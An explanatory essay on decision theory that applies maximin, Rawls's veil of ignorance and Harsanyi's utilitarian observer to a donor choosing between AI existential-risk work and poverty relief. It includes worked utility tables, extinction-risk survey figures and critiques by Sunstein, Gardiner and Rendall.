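# Maximin and Rawlsian reasoning applied to existential risk and global poverty

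## The two causes, the veil of ignorance and a worked example

Maximin, short for "maximise the minimum", is the rule of choosing the act whose worst possible result is least bad. The American philosopher John Rawls made a related idea central to political philosophy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he judged a society's inequalities by what they do for its least advantaged members. Both ideas bear on a choice facing donors, foundations and people planning their careers. They can try to prevent a catastrophe that would end human history or ruin it for good, or they can relieve the poverty of people now alive.

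"Help the worst off" can mean two things for a donor facing that choice. If "worst" describes an outcome for the world, the donor asks which possible future would be the most terrible and tries to improve on it. Human extinction is an obvious candidate. If "worst off" describes people, the donor looks for those with the poorest, shortest or most painful lives, and finds many of them living on a dollar or two a day. An act can serve one aim and do nothing for the other. A mosquito net helps a child near the bottom of the world's income distribution but does not change the chance of extinction. Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) might remove the most terrible future without making any poor person less poor.

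### Poverty and AI catastrophe in figures

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day. The line is set in 2021 dollars at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices, so it represents roughly what $3 would have bought in the United States that year. Statisticians can use it to compare countries, and the United Nations uses it to track progress towards ending extreme poverty by 2030, according to Our World in Data's *Share of population living in extreme poverty* (2026). The World Bank's *Poverty* overview puts the number of people below the line at 811 million in 2026, about one in ten, down from around 2.3 billion in 1990. Growth in East and South Asia brought most of the fall. Progress has now nearly stopped, and the Bank expects more people to be in extreme poverty in 2030 than today unless incomes per person grow faster.

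Aid to this group can save lives cheaply. GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the charities with the most effect per dollar, estimates in *Our Top Charities* that the money it directed to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024 saved one life per $5,500 on average. A net costs about $6, so this is roughly 900 nets per death averted. GiveWell calculated a lower figure for preventive malaria medicine, between $3,100 and $3,300 per life for a March 2024 grant in Burkina Faso. These are modelled averages, and they vary by programme, place and year. By comparison, US government agencies will often spend over $1 million to save a life, according to *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

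The same guide now ranks the risks of advanced AI above global poverty. It focuses on existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. People might lose control of autonomous AI systems, or a dictator might use such systems to take and keep power. Work to reduce these risks includes research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) and control (keeping a system in check even if its aims are wrong). 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people do this research.

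Estimates of extinction risk come from asking people, because nobody can count extinctions the way the World Bank counts poor households. AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. It asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. A year earlier the median had been 5%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

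There are good reasons to treat these numbers with caution. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and heard back from about a tenth. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that the framing of the 2023 survey favoured alarming answers. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that it asked about outcomes of this kind in four different ways that year and got similar answers each time. That answers the suspicion that one loaded phrase produced the results, but not whether people who build AI systems are good at forecasting such outcomes. AI Impacts itself warns that expert opinion may be inaccurate here.

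The averages also don't show how widely the researchers disagree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that among the 1,321 who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. With such a wide spread, the median does not represent a consensus. Kauk also notes that specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) have given estimates of this risk that differ about tenfold.

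A more recent set of forecasts looks lower. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. One would expect higher numbers than in the AI Impacts survey, because killing a tenth of humanity is much easier than killing everyone. Differences between the questions may partly explain the gap. The AI Impacts question has no closing date, and it also covers a future in which humanity survives but loses all control over its affairs, which need not involve mass death.

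Some people who work or have worked at AI companies give higher estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, likens the chance of extinction to a coin toss in a series of interviews described in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech site SMARTmania. The interviewers found their subjects largely through their own contacts and concede that the group is unrepresentative. This literature doesn't give donors a single number for the risk, and even a range from well under 1% to about a half would exclude some serious people's estimates.

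### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theory describes choices like this one in terms of acts, states and outcomes. An *act* is one of the options open to the chooser. The options exclude one another, so the same money cannot go to both causes. A *state* is a way the world might be that the chooser does not control. An act and a state together determine an *outcome*. If the act is carrying an umbrella and the state is rain, the outcome is staying dry but having an umbrella to carry.

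*Probability* measures how likely each state is. In the standard theory, which the statistician Leonard Savage developed, it is the strength of the chooser's belief in a state, as shown by the bets the chooser would accept. A person can therefore assign AI catastrophe a probability, such as 10%, and reason from it, even though there is no past record to give a frequency. Whether anyone is entitled to such a number is a separate question. Decision theorists use the term *decision under ignorance* for cases where the chooser has no probabilities to work with.

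*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is. For a donor who wants to do good, it measures the outcome's moral value for the world, not the donor's own comfort. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (Peres 2021) lists the conditions that a ranking of outcomes must meet before utility numbers can represent it. The ranking must be complete, meaning that the chooser can compare any two outcomes, and transitive, meaning that a chooser who ranks X above Y and Y above Z also ranks X above Z. It must also be continuous, which roughly means that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. Someone who thinks that no amount of any other good could make up for the slightest chance of extinction violates continuity, so ordinary utility numbers will misdescribe that person's values.

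### The original position

Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they had to choose before learning who in it they were. He called this imagined situation the original position, and the lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance. The parties know general facts about economics, politics and human psychology, but not their own class, talents, religion, plans in life or even generation. The veil is meant to make the choice fair. A rich man might want a principle that keeps taxes low, but a party who doesn't know whether he is rich has no reason to press for it. Rawls argued that the parties would guard against ending up in the lowest position in society, and so would choose his difference principle, which requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged group. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a similar chooser with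 an equal chance of being each person, and arrived at utilitarianism instead. Peres traces their disagreement to decision theory. When probabilities are missing, Harsanyi treats the possibilities as equally likely, while Rawls has the parties focus on the worst one.

Behind the veil of ignorance, the two meanings of "worst off" coincide. For a party who could turn out to be anyone, the worst outcome is becoming the poorest member of society, so caution about outcomes and concern for the poorest person lead to the same choice. A donor, by contrast, knows who she is and roughly where she falls in the world's income distribution, but not what will happen. The worst outcome she considers is one in which rich and poor alike lose everything. Rawls built his argument for uncertainty about who one will be, and it may not carry over to uncertainty about what will happen. Peres says that Rawls himself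 was concerned with the basic structure of a society and was much less interested in applying decision theory to practical political problems.

### The grant example

Suppose a donor can make one grant, either for work against an AI catastrophe (A) or for poverty relief (P). The donor recognises three possible states of the world, and the entries under A and P are utilities.

| State | Probability | A: work against AI catastrophe | P: poverty relief |
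|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No catastrophe either way | 0.90 | 100 | 101 |
| 2. Catastrophe unless the grant funds A | 0.02 | 100 | 1 |
| 3. Catastrophe either way | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |

Each entry is the sum of two components: 100 if the world escapes catastrophe, and 1 for the good that the aid does. In state 1 the world survives whatever the donor does, so P yields both components and A only the first. In state 2 the world survives only if the donor chooses A, and P provides the benefit of the aid before the catastrophe. In state 3 the preventive work fails, so A achieves nothing, while P still helps some people before the catastrophe.

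A state must be something the donor's choice does not affect. "Catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" would be simpler states, but a grant to A can affect which of them occurs. The three states therefore describe how the world would respond to each grant, which is already a fact before the donor chooses, even though she does not know it.

If the grant funds P, catastrophe occurs in states 2 and 3, so its total probability is 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10. If the grant funds A, catastrophe occurs only in state 3, so the residual risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe that remains after the preventive work, is 0.08. The example assigns zero probability to a fourth state, in which catastrophe occurs only if the grant funds A, for instance because safety research helps somebody build a dangerous system sooner. A reader who takes that possibility seriously would need to add a row for it.

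These numbers are all invented to make the arithmetic easy. The total risk of 10% happens to match the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, but it is not an estimate. No single grant changes the risk of an AI catastrophe by two percentage points, and a realistic figure would be orders of magnitude smaller. The utilities err in the other direction, because they understate how much worse a catastrophe would be. At GiveWell's price for nets, a grant of $5.5 million saves about 1,000 lives, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would take about eight billion. Even counting only people now alive, the ratio is in the millions, while the table uses 100 to 1.

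Counting future people would make the ratio much larger. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. Someone who cares only about the present would consider the second war about 1% worse than the first, but someone who also counts the generations it would prevent would consider it far worse, since there could be a million of them if humanity lasted another 100 million years. So the table makes A look better by exaggerating how much one grant can reduce the risk, and makes P look better by understating what is at stake.

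The example also assumes that aid does its good before any catastrophe arrives, so P still scores 1 in states 2 and 3. This is partly reasonable for mosquito nets, because a net starts to protect a child as soon as the family hangs it up. But a child who escapes malaria in 2027 and dies in a catastrophe in 2035 gains only eight years rather than the rest of a lifetime. A stricter score for P in those two states would be somewhat below 1, though still above 0 if those eight years are worth having.

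The utilities don't show who gets what. Each entry rates an outcome as a whole, so 101 could equally describe a world in which the extra unit went to people who were already rich. To consider the worst-off people as well as the worst outcome, we have to add information that isn't in the table. The unit of good that P does goes to some of the poorest people alive, and a grant to A leaves them as poor as they were.

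## Choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad

Outcome maximin is the simplest rule for a donor who wants to guard against the worst. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out its theory in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Write u(a, s) for the utility of act a in state s. The chooser first finds the lowest utility that each act can yield:

m(a) = the minimum of u(a, s) over all states s

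She then picks the act with the highest m(a). She needs no probabilities for this, which makes the rule attractive for AI catastrophe, where experts' probabilities differ widely. She doesn't strictly need utilities either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that ranking the outcomes from best to worst is enough.

In the grant example, A (work against an AI catastrophe) yields 100, 100 and 0 in the three states, so its minimum is 0. P (poverty relief) yields 101, 1 and 1, so its minimum is 1. Maximin therefore selects poverty relief.

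The margin is only one unit, but its size makes no difference. If we raise the value of escaping catastrophe from 100 to eight billion, because the table understates the stakes, the minima are still 0 and 1. If we cut the good that aid does to a thousandth of a unit, P still wins, because 0.001 is more than 0. A would still lose if the chance of state 3 fell from 8% to one in a billion, because the calculation doesn't use probabilities.

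### Residual risk

A loses because of state 3, in which the catastrophe happens despite the preventive work. Without that state, a grant to A would be certain to prevent the catastrophe. The minima would be 100 for A and 1 for P, so maximin would select A.

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let V be the value of a world that escapes catastrophe, and let b be the much smaller good that aid does in every state. There are three cases:

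- If the list contains any state in which catastrophe follows even though the grant funds A, the minimum for A is 0. The minimum for P is at least b, so P wins.
- If A prevents the catastrophe in every state where it threatens, and there is at least one such state, the minimum is V for A and b for P. A wins.
- If no state contains a catastrophe, the minimum is V for A and V + b for P. P wins.

Maximin therefore favours prevention only where it rules the catastrophe out. It ranks a grant that cuts the risk from 10% to 8% equally with a vast programme that cuts it from 10% to one in a million, since both leave state 3 possible. Nobody working on AI safety claims to be able to bring the risk to zero, so maximin does not favour prevention for real donors.

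Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, makes a similar point about US regulators facing a possible pandemic. Various policies would reduce the threat, but none can remove it, so he concludes that maximin gives the regulator no guidance. He is right if the worst case is equally bad under every policy. In the grant example, aid makes the worst case slightly better because it helps some people before the end. Maximin therefore does give guidance there, and a one-unit difference in the worst state outweighs a 99-unit difference in state 2.

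The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson defends a verdict of this kind, using an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A lake is dying for reasons scientists don't fully understand. Adding iron acetate might save it, might make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. The chemical would also harm the land animals that drink there. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst result of treatment is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Maximin therefore requires leaving the lake alone, which Hansson considers the precautionary choice because treatment could make the worst case worse.

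Like the grant, the lake treatment must be paid for whether or not it works. Hansson's reasoning is coherent, but it means a maximin chooser will refuse almost any costly remedy that might fail. Minimax regret, which compares acts by how far they fall short of the best available act in each state, recommends treating the lake.

### Acting as if there were no tomorrow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that we can't eliminate existential risk completely, because some physical disaster that began long ago in a distant galaxy might reach us at any moment. Someone who follows maximin would then choose whatever does the most good on the assumption that extinction is about to happen. Bostrom concluded that under maximin we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow. He considered this a good reason to reject the rule, and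 proposed maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe instead.

In the grant example, Bostrom's conclusion amounts to ignoring every row of the table except state 3. The utilities measure what is good for the world, so a donor who does that has no reason to throw a party for herself and would instead look for the people she could help most in the time left. A mosquito net is still worth buying if the catastrophe is some years away, but if it is tomorrow, the net would protect a child for only one night, and the donor would do better to buy painkillers or a good meal for somebody who is hungry. The earliest catastrophe on the list would therefore determine which kind of aid to choose as well as which of the two causes, and it would be a reason against nearly everything that development agencies do for the long term.

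Bostrom's conclusion assumes that preventive work changes only how likely a catastrophe is, but some work could make a catastrophe less severe. Suppose the donor has a third option, S, which pays for refuges and food stores so that survivors can rebuild. State 3 now splits in two, depending on whether the refuges work.

| State | A: work against AI catastrophe | P: poverty relief | S: refuges and food stores |
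|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No catastrophe either way | 100 | 101 | 100 |
| 2. Catastrophe unless the grant funds A | 100 | 1 | 20 |
| 3a. Catastrophe either way, refuges hold | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 3b. Catastrophe either way, refuges fail | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without the last row, the minima are 0 for A, 1 for P and 20 for S, so maximin selects the refuges (S), even though they do nothing to prevent the catastrophe. Bostrom's remark is wrong in this case, because preparing for the worst state does the most good in it. With the last row included, the minimum for S falls to 0 and maximin selects P again.

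The remark therefore holds as long as the list includes a catastrophe that nobody can make less severe, such as Bostrom's cosmic disaster. AI may well cause another, since a refuge that would protect people from a pandemic might not protect them from a hostile AI system able to find it. If the list also included futures worse than extinction, one of those would be the worst outcome, and maximin would favor an act that made it less bad.

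### The New York and Chicago jobs

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975) reports that maximin and related rules were the prevailing approach to choosing without probabilities from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s. Theorists then began to notice how often these rules recommended decisions that nobody could accept. Harsanyi's example is a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but it starts the next day, so she would have to fly there. Since dying in a plane crash is worse than having a poor job, maximin requires her to turn down Chicago, however safe the plane is and however much she wants the job. Harsanyi adds that a person who took the rule seriously could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

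He attributes the problem to maximin's violation of continuity, the principle that a small change in an outcome's probability should not make a huge difference to what it is rational to do. In the grant example, maximin selects P whether the probability of state 3 is 8%, 1% or one in a billion, but it selects A once the donor removes state 3 from the list. The whole grant therefore depends on whether the risk is one in a billion or zero, which she could not determine from any evidence.

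Phillips-Robins applies the objection to drug regulation. Trials of a new heart drug suggest that it will save thousands of lives over ten years, but experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term problem. In the worst case, millions of people take the drug and are seriously harmed. Under maximin, the regulator must reject this drug and, for the same reason, nearly any other new drug.

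Harsanyi's example depends on a passing assumption that if the New Yorker stays at home, her chance of dying from some other cause in the near future is zero. Without it, death is the worst outcome of both jobs, because a taxi might hit her in Manhattan. Maximin then no longer forbids the flight, and if the two deaths are equally bad, it doesn't recommend either job over the other. The same goes for crossing the street, because a gas leak could kill the person who stays indoors. Maximin therefore fits its usual picture as a rule for extremely timid people only when they can find a perfectly safe option. Otherwise it gives them no reason to reduce the risk, and the donor in the grant example is in that position.

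### Rawls's three conditions

Rawls has a reply to Harsanyi, which is that he never proposed maximin as a general rule. The principles that Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, defends are those a person would choose for a society in which an enemy was going to assign him his place. He introduces the link with maximin as a heuristic device, and the parties in the original position don't believe that any such enemy exists. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Rawls's description of maximin as a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Three features make a situation suitable:

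1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The chooser cares very little about gaining anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The acts that maximin rejects have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree, and he argued that they hold in the original position. They don't all hold for the New Yorker. She can estimate the chance of a crash from airlines' accident records, and she cares a great deal about having a better job than the one in New York. Rawls can therefore consistently advise her to go to Chicago.

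Harsanyi anticipated this reply. He concedes that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but argues that it does so only where it roughly agrees with expected utility, and so adds nothing. Where the two disagree, he thinks expected utility is always more sensible. This is a good argument if the chooser has probabilities, but without them she has no expected utility to compare with maximin. Harsanyi would supply them by treating the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein considers that essentially arbitrary, because having no reason to favour one possibility is not a reason to think them all equally probable.

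In *A core precautionary principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) turns Rawls's conditions into a rule for environmental policy, which says that we should take precautions against the worst case when all three conditions hold. In his example, one option will bring you either $100 or a bullet, and the other will bring you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, it seems foolhardy to go for the extra $50. Gardiner adds a fourth condition, that the outcomes must be realistic. He thinks that climate change meets the conditions, and that people already reason this way when they buy insurance.

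Gardiner claims that his principle matches our intuitions about when to be careful. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and argues that several different practices from navigation match those intuitions better. But a donor could set the intuitions aside and ask whether the conditions hold for her two causes.

AI risk comes fairly close to meeting the first condition, because researchers' estimates of it vary widely. The donor also needs to know how much her own grant would change the risk, and there is even less evidence about that. Extreme poverty fails the condition, because the World Bank can count the poor and GiveWell's estimates of what it costs to save a life are far less uncertain. Poverty is also already happening, so a donor can justify relieving it without a rule for choosing under ignorance.

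Whether the second condition holds depends on what we give up by taking the precaution. Sunstein warns that a ban on advanced AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A grant for safety research bans nothing, so we give up only what else the money could have bought, such as mosquito nets that would have saved a thousand lives. That loss is small compared with human survival, but it is hard to say that a decent person "cares very little" about it.

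The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reading by the economist Jonathan Aldred on which the condition could still hold. On his account, the chooser need only believe that the catastrophe is so bad that no gain can make up for it. A donor who believes this about extinction can grieve for the thousand people and still fund A. However, she would have to give up the continuity condition on utilities, and she would again face Harsanyi's objection about tiny probabilities.

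The third condition requires more than the possibility of an outcome that people can hardly accept, such as extinction or a child's death from malaria. According to the encyclopedia, the minimum that maximin guarantees must itself be acceptable, or there is no point in securing it. In the grant example, the guaranteed minimum is 1, which stands for a world in which everyone dies after some poor people have had a few better years, and that isn't acceptable. The donor also cares enormously about humanity's survival, which is what she could gain above that minimum.

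So Rawls's conditions don't support choosing P, as maximin does, because two of the three fail when the table includes state 3. If we delete state 3, a grant to A guarantees 100, and the donor gives up only the chance of one extra unit. This is much closer to the situation Rawls had in mind, and if she treats that unit as a minor gain, Gardiner's principle favours A. Neither Rawls nor Gardiner gives a worst-case argument for choosing poverty relief on the ground that prevention might fail.

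### Sunstein on what maximin costs

Sunstein, a legal scholar, considers cases where Rawls's second condition fails because precautions are expensive. He assumes Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. He distinguishes this from bounded uncertainty, where the probability lies in a known range, such as 10% to 20%.

Sunstein disagrees with the many economists who say that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite aversion to risk, an objection that Phillips-Robins repeats. He thinks that turning down a good gamble because of a known one-in-a-million chance of disaster shows extreme risk aversion, but that choosing the safest option under Knightian uncertainty needn't, because nobody knows the probability of disaster. He accepts that the objection has force when the probability is known to fall within a certain range.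 If we know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, a strict maximin rule would still require us to eliminate it, no matter what we had to give up.

Their underlying disagreement is about whether Knightian uncertainty exists. Phillips-Robins follows the economist Milton Friedman, who said that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. A regulator has to choose some policy, even if it is to do nothing, and her choice is a bet on one view of the risk. Sunstein replies that we can also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors. Someone who acts as if the chance were 10% may have no grounds for that figure. He asks what the probability is that AI will cause horrific harm in the next 50 years, suggests 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, and evidently thinks that nobody could defend one of these over the others.

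Sunstein seems right that a number inferred from behaviour isn't evidence, but that isn't enough to justify a donor in using maximin. He considers pure Knightian uncertainty rare, and a donor who is confident that the risk from AI is neither one in a trillion nor 99% already has very loose bounds on it. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) suggests a different basis for caution, which is to give worse scenarios more attention even when their probabilities are known.

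Sunstein thinks a regulator should ask two things before adopting maximin: how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what we lose by guarding against it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Under maximin, the regulator would ban it, but if $10 million is no great loss to the country, the ban would be foolish. The regulator can see this without knowing the probabilities, as long as she can say roughly how much better or worse each outcome is.

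In the grant example, the answers to Sunstein's questions count against choosing P, as maximin recommends. P's worst outcome is only one unit better than A's, and choosing P gives up 99 units in state 2. Without state 3, maximin recommends A, and the answers support that choice. A's worst outcome is then 99 units better than P's, and choosing A gives up only one unit in state 1.

He also describes how maximin could make a society poor. Imagine a country that faces 10, 20 or even 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser hazards, some of them 90% likely. It can eliminate any hazard at a high price. If it spends what maximin seems to require on even one catastrophe, it may have nothing left for the harms that are almost certain to happen. Somebody who would rather buy mosquito nets than fund AI safety has the same worry. The objection applies to a maximin rule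 that treats each catastrophe separately and assumes that money can eliminate it. If money can't eliminate the catastrophe, the rule no longer requires the spending, for the same reason that A lost to P.

Sunstein favours caution on AI. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as an example. He accepts the risk of taking too many precautions. He also wants regulators to consider the best cases, since new technologies may bring near-miraculous benefits. His position supports serious spending on AI safety, but it rests on his judgement of the stakes and the downsides of precautions, and he says decision theory cannot settle that judgement.

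### A conceivable catastrophe for every policy

Gardiner's fourth condition, that threats must be realistic, addresses an old problem with Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that we should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and we give up little by trying. Critics answered that there are many conceivable gods, and one might send people to hell for believing in Pascal's. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, shows that the same problem arises for anyone who tries to rule out the worst case without considering probabilities, because every policy could possibly lead to a catastrophe. High greenhouse gas emissions might ruin the planet, but in an example from the philosopher Neil Manson, cutting emissions might cause a worldwide depression that brings militarist regimes to power, which then start a nuclear war.

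We can tell a similar story about AI safety using the fourth state that the grant example left out, where catastrophe occurs only if the grant funds A. In the version of the example without state 3, A won by 100 to 1. If we add the fourth state to that version, A scores 0 in it, so A's minimum falls to 0 and maximin favors P. With enough imagination, we can do the same to P. For example, a contaminated batch of medicine could start a pandemic that kills everyone before the aid has helped anybody. Both minima are then 0, and maximin ranks the two acts equally.

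Rendall responds by bringing probabilities back. Extinction would be an enormous loss but a finite one, so it matters how likely each act is to cause it. Cutting emissions and raising them could both lead to ruin, but raising them is much more likely to, and scientists understand how it could. He would still keep a strict rule against gambling with humanity's survival, for a small number of threats backed by good evidence. He doesn't think a threat has to be likely to deserve attention. He thinks the physicist Arthur Compton was right to consider whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, even if the chance was only about three in a million.

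A plausibility threshold like Gardiner's would remove the contaminated medicine from the donor's table, and perhaps Bostrom's disaster from a distant galaxy. It wouldn't remove state 3, because it is entirely realistic that AI safety research will fail. To apply a threshold, the donor must also judge how likely each outcome is. Phillips-Robins notes that the right threshold depends on the danger, since we might accept a 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear plant but not a 0.001% risk that a new pathogen escapes from a laboratory. He concludes that a regulator who has the numbers to set such thresholds might as well use them to weigh costs and benefits directly. A donor who thinks safety research is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to hasten one has a good reason to fund it, but she can't use that reason under maximin, which ignores probabilities.

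## Harsanyi's impartial observer and the case for expected utility

The standard alternative to maximin is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. An unlikely disaster counts only in proportion to its probability. Harsanyi thought this was also the right rule behind a veil of ignorance, and that anyone who used it there would end up a utilitarian.

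### From equal chances to average utility

Harsanyi starts by distinguishing personal preferences from moral judgements. A rich man who prefers capitalism because socialism would make him a minor official is expressing a personal preference. If he chose between the two systems without knowing his place in either, he would be making a moral judgement. Harsanyi's impartial observer always chooses this way, and the observer's ranking of societies follows in four steps.

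1. A society X contains n people, whose utilities are u1, u2, …, un.
2. The observer assumes he has the same chance, 1/n, of being each of them. He imagines having that person's tastes as well as that person's circumstances, just as someone deciding whether a student hall should serve a lot of fish has to go by whether the students like it.
3. He maximises expected utility, which for X is (1/n)u1 + (1/n)u2 + … + (1/n)un.
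4. This sum equals (u1 + u2 + … + un)/n, the average utility in X. He therefore prefers the society with the higher average.

Suppose one society of three people has utilities of (10, 50, 60) and another has (20, 25, 30). The averages are 40 and 25, so the observer chooses the first. Maximin ranks the second higher because its lowest utility is 20 rather than 10. The observer accepts a loss of 10 units for the worst-off person because the other two gain 25 and 30.

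These numbers are utilities, not incomes, so they already reflect the fact that a hundred dollars does far more for someone living on $3 a day than for a banker. The observer will therefore favour a good deal of redistribution, but he gives a unit of utility the same weight whether it goes to a poor person or a rich one.

### Rawls's objections to the observer

Rawls denied that the parties in the original position could use the probability 1/n. *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness* (Chung 2022) quotes Rawls as saying that they "have no basis for probability calculations", because the veil hides all knowledge of likelihoods. He accepted that equal probabilities would be reasonable if the parties had to use some, but he objected to using any probabilities without evidence for them.

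Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid assigning probabilities. Suppose you are offered a free choice between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if she loses. If you take the first, you are acting as if her chance of winning were at least a half, even if you have never estimated it. By the same reasoning, a person who follows maximin behind the veil is acting as if she were certain, or nearly certain, to end up in the worst position, and Harsanyi saw no justification for such pessimism.

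The three-person societies show how much pessimism maximin can require. If p is the chance of being the worst-off person and the remaining chance is split equally between the other two places, expected utility is 55 − 45p in the first society and 27.5 − 7.5p in the second. The second is better only if p is above about 73%, compared with 33% if all three places were equally likely. If we raised the top two utilities in the first society into the thousands, p would have to be close to 100% for the second to be better.

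This reply shows that maximin choices look like extreme bets, but we can infer a probability from behaviour without there being any grounds for it, as Sunstein said of his Labradors. In a footnote, Harsanyi gives another defence that needs no evidence about likelihoods. He says we can read the equal chances as a moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. On that reading, 1/n is a weight, so Rawls's complaint about missing evidence doesn't apply. But the argument then no longer derives utilitarianism from rational choice alone, because its premises include a large part of the utilitarian's moral view.

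Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about which choice would be easier to defend to one's descendants. Rawls thought it was the cautious one. Harsanyi answered that everyone except the worst-off person could complain about an ancestor who had voted for maximin, particularly if maximin had deprived them of a life-saving drug or an education.

Rawls also objected to how Harsanyi measures utility. Harsanyi follows John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose method infers utilities from choices between gambles. If you are indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, your utility for B is halfway between your utilities for A and C. Rawls thought such numbers mostly reflect how much people like gambling, and that this has no moral importance. Harsanyi replied that they reflect how much people want things. Suppose a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, although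 the ticket is worth only $1 on average. On Harsanyi's account, he need not have any special love of risk. He may want $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as he wants to keep his $5.

### Utility and welfare

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark took this point further. Harsanyi shows that the observer maximises average utility, but utilitarians want to maximise welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. These are the same only if the utilities we infer from choices between gambles measure welfare. In *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, Daskal (2015) traces this objection to a 1976 article by Sen and notes that it has become the standard one.

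Suppose each person's utility is the square root of his or her welfare. In one society, two people have welfare of 100 and 0. In another, both have 36. Average welfare is higher in the first, at 50 against 36. But the utilities are 10 and 0 in the first society and 6 and 6 in the second, so average utility is 5 against 6. An observer following Harsanyi's rule therefore chooses the second society, even though it has less welfare. We can't tell from people's choices between gambles whether they are cautious about welfare, as in this example, or whether welfare itself rises more slowly than we assumed.

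The philosopher John Broome defends Harsanyi here. One defence is that we have no other scale for how much better one life is than another, so the numbers derived from choices between gambles may be the best measure of welfare there is. This is plausible for small differences in comfort but harder to accept for human extinction, because few people have ever made a considered choice between gambles on it. The donor in the grant example has to use her own moral judgement to decide the value of survival, since no theorem about gambling determines it.

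### A disagreement about morality

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two disagree about morality, although Harsanyi's proof is so short that it can look as if Rawls simply made a mistake in decision theory. On his reading, Rawls deliberately excluded probabilities because he wanted to model separate people who each have to accept the terms on which they live together. Harsanyi's observer, who adds up everyone's prospects as if they belonged to one person, represents an ideal of impersonality. Technical arguments can't settle the dispute because the choice of decision rule depends on which ideal we want the original position to represent.

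Rawls argued that utilitarians overlook the distinction between persons. If I accept a painful operation to have a healthier old age, I get the benefit of my own suffering, but when a society makes its poorest members poorer so that others gain more, the poorest get nothing in return. Chung points out that Rawls made this complaint only on behalf of people near the bottom. He thought the better-off had no prior claim to their advantages and had already received enough from social cooperation to compensate them for any further gains they gave up.

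Daskal traces the dispute to the continuity condition that Harsanyi accused maximin of violating. A Rawlsian could reply that some losses are so grave that no chance of a lesser gain justifies risking them. Daskal thinks this might support part of Rawls's case for basic liberties, but not the difference principle. People take painkillers for headaches despite a very slight risk to their most important plans, which suggests that few of us draw such a sharp line between our interests.

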